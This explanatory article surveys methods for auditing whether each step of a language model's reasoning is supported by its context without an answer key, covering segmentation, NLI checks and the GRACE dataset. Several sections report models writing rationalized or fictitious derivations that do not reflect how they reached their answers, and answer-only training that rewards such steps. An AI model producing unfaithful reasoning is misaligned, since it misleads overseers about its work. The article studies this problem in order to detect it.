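# Checking the steps of a language model's reasoning for support when there is no answer key

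## What does a grounding audit check when there is no answer key?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. A step-level grounding audit checks whether each statement in that reasoning is supported by the material the model received or by earlier steps. The audit needs no answer key, whereas developers usually judge a model by comparing its answers with known correct ones and counting the matches. The auditor is usually a program that itself calls on a language model. It splits the reasoning into statements and gives a verdict on each, so a reader can see where the argument lacks support.

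An invented case has all the parts. Someone gives a model three sentences about a bridge and asks a question about them.

> Context: "The bridge opened in 1931. It closed for repairs in 1968 and reopened in 1970. The toll was abolished at the reopening."
>
> Question: for how many years was a toll collected?
>
> T1 "First I need the years in which a toll was charged."
>
> T2 "The bridge opened in 1931 and charged a toll from the first day."
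>
> T3 "It closed for repairs in 1968."
>
> T4 "So tolls were collected for 37 years."
>
> T5 "The toll was dropped because the building loan had been repaid."
>
> Answer: 37 years.

Nothing in the context fixes when the toll began or why it ended.

### The basic terms

T1 to T5 make up the reasoning trace, the written steps a model produces before or alongside its answer. The annotator instructions in *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) define it as a "step-by-step sequence of intermediate thoughts or operations" leading to the answer. A segment is a part of the trace that receives its own verdict. Here every segment is a sentence, but an auditor may also use clauses, paragraphs or extracted claims. The context is the question plus any documents, case notes or rules the model had to work from. A premise is an earlier segment or a piece of context that a segment depends on.

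A reference answer, also called a gold answer, is a known correct answer or a model solution with which one could compare the output. A method is reference-free if it uses neither when it judges a trace. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, an early set of automatic scores for reasoning, drew the line by asking what the trace is held up against. A reference-free score compares the trace with the source text, and a reference-based score compares it with a human solution. In symbols, with C for the context and S = (s₁, …, sₙ) for the trace, a reference-free audit computes

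f(C, S) → (y₁, …, yₙ)

where yᵢ is the verdict on segment sᵢ. There is no slot for a correct answer. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, a collection of human verdicts on single reasoning steps, use nearly the same form. They add an error category and a written explanation whenever a step fails.

Many audits borrow their basic test from natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. For example, "The bridge closed for repairs in 1968" entails "The bridge was shut at some point in 1968", contradicts "The bridge stayed open throughout 1968" and is neutral towards "The repairs were expensive". Entailment here is looser than logical proof. It requires only that a person who reads the first text would normally conclude that the second is most likely true. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*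 (2015) supplied a large set of sentence pairs, labelled in these three ways, for training models on the task.

### Grounded, validly inferred, true, process-faithful

People who call a reasoning step "correct" or "faithful" may mean any of four things, and a grounding audit checks only some of them.

A claim is grounded if one can trace it through acceptable inferences to the context or another permitted source. For a whole step to be grounded, Pham and colleagues require that every claim it introduces either have direct support in the context or follow from the context by valid deduction, for instance by combining facts from two passages. A claim is validly inferred if it follows from the premises the step offers for it, however bad those premises are. A claim is true if it matches the world. A step is process-faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's answer.

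In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) use the year of Einstein's death to distinguish groundedness from validity. The same example can illustrate all four properties. Suppose the context is a document that contains the sentence "Albert Einstein was born in 1879 and died in 1965," although he actually died in 1955. In each row below, the claim about the year of death has exactly one of the properties.

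| Step in the trace | How the model really got the year | The one property that holds |
|---|---|---|
| "He was born in 1879, so he died in 1965." | It copied the year from the document. | Grounded |
| "He was born in 1879 and died on his 90th birthday, so he died in 1969." | It produced 1969 first and then a birthday to fit. | Validly inferred |
| "He played the violin, so he died in 1955." | It reproduced the year from its training data. | True |
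| "1970 is a round number, so he died in 1970." | It picked the year for its roundness. | Process-faithful |

The middle column is stipulated. Nobody can determine it from the text, which sets process faithfulness apart from the other three. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judges cannot rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A good argument for the right answer is not evidence of faithfulness either, and a definition by Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), warns against confusing the two. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, which rest on differing assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*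 (2026) notes. The choice of measure can change the result considerably. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether models acknowledge the hints that influenced them, overall faithfulness was 69.7% according to one automatic classifier and 82.6% according to another.

An auditor who compares text with text cannot observe the model's processing. Pham and colleagues therefore treat a step's accuracy about that processing and its agreement with the source document as separate properties, because a step can have either without the other.

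In practice, grounded statements are usually true, since most documents are right about most things. But a grounded statement can be false when the source is wrong or when an audit lets a false early statement stand. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) check each statement in a trace against the earlier ones, and they state that their labels do not certify factual correctness. If an early premise is false and the later reasoning follows coherently from it, the later segments can still be labeled supported.

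Groundedness and validity overlap more than the table suggests. A conclusion that goes beyond its premises and has no other support is both invalid and ungrounded, because a grounded step must trace back to the context through acceptable inferences. A valid inference from a bad premise causes more trouble, because someone who checks only that inference will accept it. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) introduced the name "accumulation error" for a step that follows from an earlier wrong step. The term also fits a step whose premise is merely ungrounded.

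Published papers use the key terms inconsistently. Lee and Hockenmaier found that "faithfulness" most often means consistency with the question and the earlier steps, but other researchers use it to mean an accurate account of the model's internal process. In *GRACE*, "faithful" means grounded. Some papers use "hallucination" for both nonsense and unsupported content, while others use it only for unsupported content. Readers therefore can't interpret a figure for "faithful reasoning" without knowing which property the researchers measured.

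### Why do without references?

If a trusted reference solution exists, comparing a trace with it is an obvious check. But Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) note in *ReCEval* that human-written reasoning chains take time and money to collect, and that a comparison is only as good as the selection of chains behind it, because a problem may have more than one correct chain. A model that solves a problem by a sound method the human writer didn't use will look wrong.

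Benchmarks that use references still have to account for good steps that none of the references contains. *HOLogicBench* (2026) scores logical reasoning against up to three reference derivations per output, and its judge labels such steps "valid but non-reference". The other statuses are "matched", "incorrect" and "unsupported".

An open-ended question may have no answer key to compare a model's reasoning with. Kohli and colleagues took 40 real patient cases from practising physicians and had a model recommend the next clinical step, with reasons. Answering such questions means reasoning from incomplete evidence to a plausible recommendation, and a complete set of acceptable arguments would be hard to write, if anyone could write it. An auditor can still check whether the case notes support the model's claims about the patient.

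Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, examined the quality of the references in P-FOLIO, a dataset of logic problems in which people wrote out derivations and recorded the premises behind each step. They had a language model translate the conclusion of each step into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements about objects and their properties. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then checked whether the cited premises entail the conclusion. They do exactly when the premises and the negation of the conclusion cannot all be true together.

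Of 386 derivations, 202 (52.3%) passed, which means that every translated step followed from its cited premises and the derivation established the required result. Ansari and Liza warn against reading this as the accuracy of human reasoning, and their step counts support this warning. The solver checked 1,305 steps and found 230 that the cited premises did not entail. When Ansari and Liza rechecked those 230 against all the premises of the problem, 191 were entailed, so the writers had failed to cite premises they needed. For instance, one writer concluded that some German politician had sat in two named parliaments and cited the premise about the parliaments, but not the premise that the man was a German and a politician.

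That left 39 steps, which Ansari and Liza examined by hand. They traced 11 failures to the automatic translation and 7 to errors in the dataset's own logical formulas. The other 21 were human reasoning errors. In one, the premise was that a Harry Styles song is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century, and the writer concluded that it was neither. But ¬(A ∧ B) implies only that at least one of the two is false (¬A ∨ ¬B), and nothing in the problem ruled out that the song was from the 12th century.

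The error rate was low, at 21 in 1,305 checked steps (about 1.6%), but the sample was favourable because Ansari and Liza had already excluded 354 problems whose premises, as the dataset formalised them, did not yield the labelled answer. The finding matters most to anyone who scores a model by its agreement with such derivations, because a disagreement may come from the model's error, the writer's error or a missing citation, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Ansari and Liza's own check is reference-free, using only each step and its premises.

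An auditor with no answer key cannot certify that the final answer is right and has no independent way to catch mistakes in the context itself, so a reliable key is still worth using where one exists.

### From chain scores to step verdicts

The first reference-free methods scored whole chains of reasoning. Golovneva and colleagues measured grounding by similarity. They turned each step and each source sentence into a vector, took the cosine between the step and its closest source sentence, and rescaled it as (1 + cosine)/2, so that 1 meant a perfect match. A separate NLI model estimated the probability of a contradiction. Prasad and colleagues tested these scores on chains with planted errors. The similarity scores correlated at 0.62 with invented content but only 0.40 with negated statements, while the contradiction scores correlated at 0.20 with invented content and 0.82 with negated statements.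 Their own method, which treats a chain as an informal proof and scores it with entailment models and a measure of information gain, reached 0.89 and 0.88. He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *SOCREVAL*, dropped the specialised models and prompted GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for a single quality score from 1 to 5. Better prompting raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.40 to 0.58. Part of the improved prompt had GPT-4 answer the question first, so its own answer served as a reference. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *New Evaluation, Library, and Analysis of Step-by-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 tended to mark sound reasoning as wrong when it could not solve the problem itself. Work from 2025 and 2026 has shifted to judging single steps. Pham and colleagues, for example, had people label 2,044 steps one at a time.

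### The four stages of an audit

An audit of this newer kind can run in four stages. The auditor first splits the trace into segments. Where the splits fall matters because a segment that contains two claims still gets only one verdict. The auditor then selects the segments that need support, leaving out ones like "Let me reread the question", which contains no claim that a document could support. In the third stage, the auditor checks each selected segment against the context and the earlier segments, often with NLI labels. Some audits add a fourth label, implied support, for premises that make a claim plausible without establishing it.

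The last stage combines the local results. A segment may follow from a premise that is itself unsupported, so the auditor has to trace the support back towards the context before giving a verdict. Kohli and colleagues do this by searching a graph of premises and conclusions.

Some methods don't separate all the stages. Kohli and colleagues skip selection and audit every segment after the context. A direct judge, which is a language model asked to label the steps, uses no separate procedure to combine local checks.

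## Why does checking the final answer miss unsupported steps?

Suppose the town's records show that the bridge charged a toll from its first day until it closed in 1968. Then 37 years is the right answer, and anyone who checks the model's answer against a key will mark it correct. But the context still doesn't support two claims in the trace, T2 about the start of the toll and T5 about the building loan. Comparing answers gives one verdict on the whole trace, which would be the same whether or not the context supported those claims.

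### How a bad step can leave the answer right

T5 can't make the answer wrong because nothing depends on it. The model had already reached 37 years in T4 and could have given any reason for the end of the toll. An error can also occur in a step that leads to the answer and still leave the answer correct. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of a solver that computes x = −5 instead of x = 5 when the question asks only for |x|.

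T2 does matter to the answer, since 37 years follows only if collection began in 1931. The claim happens to be true, but the model couldn't have known that from the three sentences it received. Pham and colleagues describe a real case like this. The question asked for the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team is based. The passages named his club, IF Brommapojkarna, but did not state its location outright. The model supplied the fact that Bromma is a district of Stockholm and answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport, which matched the key. Human annotators marked the step as ungrounded. One passage called another club a "Stockholm rival", so a lenient auditor might find implied support for the city, though not for the statement about Bromma.

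In mathematics, an unsupported step can be an assumption that isn't given in the problem. A solver looking for the largest possible area of a triangle might assume that the triangle is equilateral. If the largest one is equilateral, the answer is correct, even though the solver hasn't proved it.

Errors can also cancel out. If the model had misread both dates by two years, writing 1933 for the opening and 1970 for the closure, the subtraction would still have given 37. Mang and colleagues give the example of simplifying 16/64 by striking out the two sixes, an invalid method that gives the correct answer, 1/4.

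A model sometimes corrects its own error before answering. One logic question in Pham and colleagues' data gave the principle that a person commits fraud by selling an item they know to be defective while telling the buyer it is sound. It then applied this to a man who sold a bicycle while "knowing very little about its condition". In its first step, the model accepted the charge of fraud. In the next, it noted that nothing established that the seller knew of a defect, and it chose the right option. Checking only that answer would miss the misreading in the first step, which remains in the trace.

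Finally, a model may guess. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and a model can write a justification for whichever option it picked. When there are no options to choose from, a model can still recall the right answer from memory. Mang and colleagues had a small model answer competition problems without written reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model's written solution had jumped to the right result without deriving it, which they call a "miracle step", compared with 63% for other flawed solutions with right answers.

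Mang and colleagues consider memorised answers a likely contributor. Including the right answer among 64 candidates is a weak form of recall, but it happens much more often than chance would predict. In one of the benchmarks, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 numbers drawn at random would include the right one about 6% of the time.

A grounding audit catches a guess only if the justification contains an unsupported step. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes right answers that come with "a rationalized but fictitious derivation". If every step of such a derivation is supported, the audit will pass it, because it doesn't test process faithfulness, which is whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

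### Grounded traces with wrong answers, and questions with no key

A trace can also reach a wrong answer when every step is supported. Another trace about the bridge reads: "The bridge opened in 1931. It reopened in 1970, and the toll ended then. That was 39 years after the opening. Answer: 39 years." Every sentence of the reasoning follows from the context. But 39 years is the answer to a different question, and it is two years too high because nobody paid a toll while the bridge was closed. An auditor can catch this error only by checking the final answer as one more segment. A misprint in the context can also lead a grounded trace to a wrong answer. Pham and colleagues report that some fully grounded traces in their data end in wrong answers, but they don't give a count.

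Some questions have no single answer to check. If someone asks whether the town should bring back the toll, a model might argue from T5 that the loan is paid off and the toll has no purpose. An auditor can flag that premise without an answer key. The clinical recommendations that Kohli and colleagues audited raise the same difficulty with higher stakes.

Without an answer key, a common substitute is having the model answer several times and checking whether the answers agree. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) show that agreement can mislead in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*. They asked a model where a multinational company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four outputs named New York, but each reached it through a different company (Smith Barney, "Smith & Nance" and Ogilvy), and the answer was wrong.

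Their method, RACE, therefore scores the reasoning R and the answer A to a question Q together. It starts from an identity in information theory:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q)

H measures how much the outputs vary from sample to sample, and I measures how much knowing either the reasoning or the answer reduces uncertainty about the other. RACE estimates each term on the right side of the equation. It uses an NLI model to test whether the steps of the main trace conflict with the other samples, and it measures how much the answers vary and how well the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers. A fourth score is the share of names in the original trace that disappear when another model condenses it to its essential steps, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of speculation. RACE adds the four scores together.

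On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, RACE reached an AUROC of 81.0 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, compared with 78.2 for the best answer-only method. AUROC is the probability, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen bad output receives a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, so 50 is chance. RACE also led in most other comparisons.

This is evidence that the reasoning carries information about the answer. But Wang and colleagues counted an output as bad when its answer disagreed with the known one, so the result isn't evidence about unsupported steps behind right answers. Consistency also doesn't show that a step is grounded, because a model can invent the same toll date in every sample.

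### GRACE: 2,044 steps with human verdicts

Measuring the gap between answers and steps directly requires traces in which people have judged every step. GRACE, published by Pham and colleagues in June 2026, provides such traces for questions from four existing datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. ReClor and LogiQA contain logic problems about a short text. ReClor's problems come from business and law school admission tests, and LogiQA's come from Chinese civil service exams. Many of these problems ask about facts outside the text, such as what would weaken an argument if it were true. Pham and colleagues excluded them, which removed more than half of both sets.

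Ten models then answered the questions: eight open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt required them to reason only from the references, so a true statement from memory, like the one about Bromma, breaks the instructions. It also fails GRACE's definition of a context-faithful step, which must trace back to the context.

Pham and colleagues derived their error categories from the data. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, described in its own words what was wrong with more than 30,000 steps. Clustering software sorted the descriptions into 138 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into eight categories. Four belong to the GRACE-Inference track, which covers the logic problems, and four to GRACE-Grounding, which covers the Wikipedia questions.

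| Track | Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Reversed reasoning | The step inverts a logical or causal relation | A group must be united to influence legislation; the step makes the inability to unite the requirement |
| Inference | Wrong argument reading | The step mistakes what the passage claims | Napoleon becomes a member of the alliance that fought him |
| Inference | Rule violation | The step breaks a stated condition | Berto does not go to Canada; the step sends him there |
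| Inference | Overreaching claim | The conclusion is stronger than the premises | "Almost all" advances become "every" advance |
| Grounding | Groundedness violation | No reference supports the claim | A director died in Rome, because the only embassy mentioned is there |
| Grounding | Contradiction | The step opposes an explicit statement | The text has the French winning at Borodino; the step has the Russians |
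| Grounding | Confusion | The step attaches a fact to the wrong thing | Finland gets the Dutch name for a type of college |
| Grounding | Evidence neglect | The step overlooks information that is present | The text dates the Circus Maximus; the step finds no date |

In the human-labelled data, groundedness violations make up 46.2% of the errors on the Grounding track. On the Inference track, overreaching claims and wrong argument readings each account for 34.4%.

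Three language models labelled all 160,000 traces. Pham and colleagues drew a training set of 6,915 traces from those on which the models largely agreed, and a test set of 437 traces, with 2,044 steps, from those on which they disagreed. Four human annotators labelled the test set in two pairs. Both members of a pair labelled every step, and a fifth person settled their disagreements. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement corrected for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82 for whether a step was faithful and 0.75 for the error category. The annotators could see the correct answer, which may have made them more forgiving of steps that led towards it.

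Of the test traces with at least one ungrounded step, 49.5% still reached the correct final answer, so an answer key would have passed about half of them. The share was 47.3% on the Inference track and 51.6% on the Grounding track. Grounding questions require free-text answers, so lucky guesses from a list of options can't explain the result there. These figures don't measure the share of correct answers that came from traces with ungrounded steps, because that would also require counting the correct answers from traces without them.

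The GRACE share also isn't a rate for ordinary output, because a set built from disagreements leaves out most of the gross errors that every automatic judge would flag and most of the clean traces that every judge would accept. I expect gross errors to lead to a wrong answer more often than subtle ones do. If so, the share would be lower in ordinary output, but the GRACE figures can't confirm this.

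Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, tested small models on news questions without selecting for disagreement, though they used another language model as the judge. The context supported 67.4% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers, but only 6% of its traces had no unsupported sentences. The second criterion is very strict for long traces, since if each of 40 sentences independently had a 95% chance of being supported, only about 13% of traces would pass.

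Many of the flagged sentences were also transitions or asides. Nie and colleagues used ablation to find the sentences most relevant to the answer, and 39.1% of traces were clean on this key path. So much of the trouble was of the T5 kind, but not all of it.

An unsupported sentence that didn't make one answer wrong may still make another wrong. Nie and colleagues took reasoning traces with correct answers, had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported sentences, and gave these questions to the same model. It failed on 59.5% of them. That figure is inflated because they generated five questions for each trace and kept the one that produced the most errors.

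### Right answers with flawed derivations in mathematics

Mang and colleagues found many flawed solutions that reached the correct answer in mathematics, where answer checking looks safest because a wrong method seldom produces the right number by accident. With four annotators, they sorted such solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model into six types. The most common type, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Miracle steps and generalising from a few examples each accounted for 21 cases.

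They then gave stronger models 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. Of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 4 had flawed derivations. The figures were 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet, and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These are all 2025 models, and the questions were chosen to elicit the problem, so the fractions indicate little more than that larger models can also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning.

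*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, September 2026) reports a more recent audit with a far more lopsided result. Yue and Qu gave a 7-billion-parameter model hard geometry problems, with the facts visible in each diagram written out as text, and sampled 16 solutions to each. For 195 problems with at least one correct answer, they selected one solution that reached the correct answer and one strong solution that reached a wrong one. GPT-5.4 then audited each solution separately. It saw the problem and the given facts, but not the correct answer, the other solution, or any indication of which solution it was auditing.

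| Trace selected | Supported | Refuted | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 12 | 181 | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 195 | 0 |

Only 6.2% of the traces with correct answers passed. The most common first errors were geometric relations the model invented, such as parallel lines that were never mentioned, and theorems applied before their conditions were met.

People reviewed 20 of the auditor's verdicts on traces with correct answers, including all 12 that it had passed, and agreed with every one. A second model agreed on 33 of 34. But the people reviewed only eight of the 181 refutations. About 12% of all refutations depended on details that the text left open, such as the order of points on an arc, and some of those steps may have been fine. Removing that share from the 181 would still leave roughly 160.

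The sample is the larger reason for caution. The model was small and the problems were hard, and about 24% of single attempts were correct. In 70 of the 195 problems, the model reached the right number only once or twice in 16 attempts, and we would expect to find lucky answers among these. The model had also trained on 4,901 solutions selected for their correct answers, and the reasoning in some of them may have been no better. Yue and Qu therefore do not claim that 6.2% of traces are valid in general.

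The auditor rejected nearly every trace, including those in the wrong-answer row, so its verdicts could rarely pick out the right answer. The two traces in a pair tied in 177 of 195 cases. An audit this strict and an answer key are poor substitutes for each other.

### What happens when training rewards only the answer

Missing unsupported steps matters when developers train models on final answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Yue and Qu point out that the reward for a correct number is the same whether the model reached it through a valid derivation, a lucky guess, a copied value or a pair of cancelling errors.

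Pham and colleagues tested the effect with a common method called GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same question. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (σ + ε)

where R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely as a whole, including any ungrounded steps in it.

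One version of the training rewarded word overlap with the correct answer (F1), with a penalty for bad formatting. The other added the fraction of steps that a separate model judged to be grounded:

R = R_format + F1 + (1/K) Σ sₖ

K is the number of steps, and sₖ is 1 if step k passes and 0 if it fails. The model that supplied these verdicts had been trained on GRACE's training set. The faithfulness score in the last column is the average of Qwen3.5-27B's verdicts on the steps in the finished model's traces, as a percentage.

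| Model size | Training | Inference F1 | Grounding F1 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 |
| 1.7B | Answer reward | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 |
| 1.7B | Answer and step reward | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 |
| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 |
| 4B | Answer reward | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 |
| 4B | Answer and step reward | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 |

In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, rewarding only the answer more than doubled the score on the Wikipedia questions but lowered faithfulness by about four points. Adding the step reward raised faithfulness to 74.6 and improved the answers further. In the 4-billion-parameter model, rewarding only the answer did not cause a similar drop in faithfulness, and adding the step reward raised faithfulness by only one point. Answer-only training can therefore make reasoning less grounded, but this experiment doesn't show that it generally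 does.

The gain from the step reward may also be overstated. Qwen3.5-27B, which scored faithfulness in the final evaluation, was also one of the three models that labeled the reward model's training data, so part of the improvement may be a better fit to how that model labels steps. The reward is an average over steps and the final score is also an average, so a model could raise both by padding its trace with safe restatements of the context. These problems are less likely to explain the improvement in the answers, which Pham and colleagues scored against the answer key.

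Nie and colleagues report the same tension in their small models, where rewarding only the final answer increased unsupported statements in the reasoning. As a remedy, they score each sentence when the answer is correct, giving +1 if it is supported and −1 if it is not. The model also restarts from the last point before its first unsupported sentence, so the two continuations can be compared directly. *FaithRL* (2026), which has the same aim, gives credit only to supported steps and concentrates the penalties on unsupported ones.

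## How is a trace cut into segments?

Any score that counts grounded steps depends on what the auditor treats as a step. T2 in the bridge trace reads "The bridge opened in 1931 and charged a toll from the first day." The context supports the first half but not the second. If the auditor keeps the sentence as one segment, a lenient checker may pass all of it because the context supports the opening date. If the auditor cuts the sentence in two, T2a ("The bridge opened in 1931") passes and T2b ("The bridge charged a toll from the first day") fails.

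The cut makes T4, "So tolls were collected for 37 years", harder to check because it now depends on three premises (T2a, T2b and T3) instead of two (T2 and T3). A checker that overlooks T2b will find no error, since the subtraction is correct and both dates are in the context.

An auditor can also leave T2 whole and apply a stricter test. Pham and colleagues pass a step only if every claim in it has support, so T2 would fail. But the checker then has to identify both claims on its own. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which trains a model to split statements for fact-checking, reports a recurring error in which a multipart statement was left whole and accepted on partial evidence.

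### Fixed rules

The simplest segmenter is a short program that cuts the raw text at certain characters. It needs almost no compute, gives the same result every time and doesn't change the wording. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a study of how models revisit their own reasoning, makes each non-empty line a segment and stores the positions of its first and last characters, so a reader can find the segment in the trace.

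The most common rule is to cut at blank lines. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports this rule by citing PRM800K, a large collection of mathematical solutions with human judgments of each step, where paragraph breaks often mark the start of a new subgoal. The paper also acknowledges that there are few direct tests of segmentation methods.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, a system in which several language models pool their verdicts on a trace, explain how the blank-line rule fails. A blank line can fall inside a piece of code, a derivation that runs over several lines or a list of cases. A model may also use single line breaks, or hardly any, and then the rule finds little to cut. Their own pattern requires the end of a sentence before the gap:

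`(?<=[.!?])\s*\n\s*\n+`

The part in round brackets requires a full stop, an exclamation mark or a question mark before the break. Each `\s*` allows for stray spaces, and the two `\n` symbols require at least two line breaks. Lines of code and algebra rarely end in one of those three marks, so a blank line between them usually no longer causes a cut. If a model writes "1968 − 1931", leaves a blank line and then writes "= 37", the new pattern keeps the calculation in one segment, while the older rule puts "= 37" in a separate segment that nobody could check on its own.

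Apart from tolerating stray spaces, the new pattern can only remove cuts. If the bridge trace were one paragraph, all five sentences would share a verdict. The pattern also misses paragraph breaks that follow a colon or a closing quotation mark. Even if every sentence had its own paragraph, T2 would still not be split. Wang, Singh and colleagues used the step boundaries that came with the benchmarks, so their scores don't show how well the pattern works.

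Another kind of rule cuts the trace at certain words. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses markers such as "Therefore", "However" and "Finally", then merges any fragment shorter than 100 characters. That may suit long mathematical traces, but the longest sentence in the bridge trace, T2, has 64 characters, so no sentence there would get its own verdict.

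### A language model as segmenter

A language model can split a trace where the meaning changes. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for mapping the structure of long traces, treats each sentence as one segment unless its clauses serve different purposes. In its example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check," the first clause states a result and the second announces a check, so only the first contains something to verify. Punctuation alone wouldn't show where to cut, since most commas don't separate clauses with different purposes. But both halves of T2 state facts about the bridge, so a segmenter that cuts only where the purpose changes would probably leave it whole.

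Wang, Singh and colleagues decided not to use a model as the segmenter because its cuts can change from one run to the next and it may alter the text while copying it. Alterations are the more serious problem for an audit. If the segmenter rewrites T2 as "The bridge opened as a toll bridge in 1931", the auditor will judge a sentence that the original model never wrote.

A prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training a reasoning model, forbids such changes. Every character of the trace has to end up in exactly one segment, so that joining the segments restores the original:

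s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = S

A program can test this equation and reject any output that breaks it. The test doesn't catch unstable cuts, because the equation holds whether T2 is one segment or two. An auditor could reduce both problems by using a fixed rule to find the sentences and asking the model only which ones to divide.

It is also unclear how well people agree on the cuts. Lee and colleagues had pairs of annotators label the same traces, and the pairs largely agreed on what each segment does (Krippendorff's α = 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement) and on the links between segments (α = 0.92). However, one of the researchers had cut up the traces beforehand, so the study did not test whether two people would cut a trace in the same places.

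### Extracting and rewriting claims

The methods above keep the wording of the trace, but fact-checkers often replace it with new sentences that make one claim each. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to judge long answers one "atomic fact" at a time, and Kamoi and colleagues found in the same year that fine splitting improved NLI-based checks.

The extractor takes a sentence and its surrounding text and produces a list of claims. A checker may receive each claim without that context, so the extractor also has to rewrite the claim to stand alone. For example, T3, "It closed for repairs in 1968", becomes "The bridge closed for repairs in 1968".

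This rewriting can introduce errors. The sentence before T3 ends by mentioning the toll, so an extractor might take "it" to mean toll collection and write "Toll collection stopped for repairs in 1968", which would give T4 a premise that isn't in the trace. In T2b, "the first day" is unclear unless the segment mentions the opening. If the extractor writes "The bridge charged a toll from its opening in 1931", the supported date is back in the same segment as the unsupported claim. The extractor can avoid this by writing "The bridge charged a toll from the day it opened".

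Splitting can also delete a claim. An extractor might split T5, "The toll was dropped because the building loan had been repaid," into "The toll was dropped" and "The building loan had been repaid", losing the claim that one caused the other. If the context confirmed both parts, the audit would pass T5 even if nothing supported the causal claim.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reject atomic claims in *ETRACER*, a system for linking generated answers to their sources, because splitting adds errors and produces units that don't match the way people read. The system compares each sentence of the answer with each sentence of the source and marks the pair +1 for support, −1 for contradiction or 0 for neither. This helps readers find the relevant line, but the marks don't show when support is partial. For T2, the first sentence of the context would probably get a +1, even though it supports only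 half of T2.

How finely to split also depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that splitting doesn't consistently help across inputs of different lengths and checkers of different strengths. It proposes using the checker's confidence as a guide to how finely to split, since confidence requires no known answers and correlated strongly with accuracy in its tests. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* instead trains the splitter to suit a particular checker, which raised a fact-checking score by up to 6.24 points, according to *CREDENCE*. A splitter trained this way could learn to phrase claims so that they are easy for the checker to verify, rather than to represent the trace accurately.

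### Premises and conclusions inside a step

Prasad and colleagues split each step into parts according to their role in the argument. In one of their examples, "Gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes moon to orbit earth," the first half is a premise and the second is a conclusion. A language-processing model finds the parts by looking for a subject, a verb and an object. The method then assigns each part a role based on its position and the structure of the sentence. An NLI model can then estimate whether the premises in the step entail the conclusion.

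How well the trace is split matters a great deal. The table shows the correlation between this within-step score and three kinds of planted error. Prasad and colleagues took the ideal units from the dataset's proof trees.

| Source of the units | Invented content | Negated statements | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic split | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Dataset's proof trees | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

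In the bridge trace, T4 has only one unit, so a within-step check has no premise to use and the auditor must look to earlier steps. T5 puts its conclusion first. A splitter that relied only on word order would reverse the argument and treat the end of the toll as the reason for repaying the loan.

### Hierarchies of goals and steps

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing an audit among many independent auditors. It arranges segments in five levels: goal, strategy, tactic, step and operation. A language model builds this hierarchy in five stages. It identifies the levels, cuts the text within each one, records links such as "depends on" and "contradicts", assigns each segment to a program, a language model or a person, and assembles everything into a graph.

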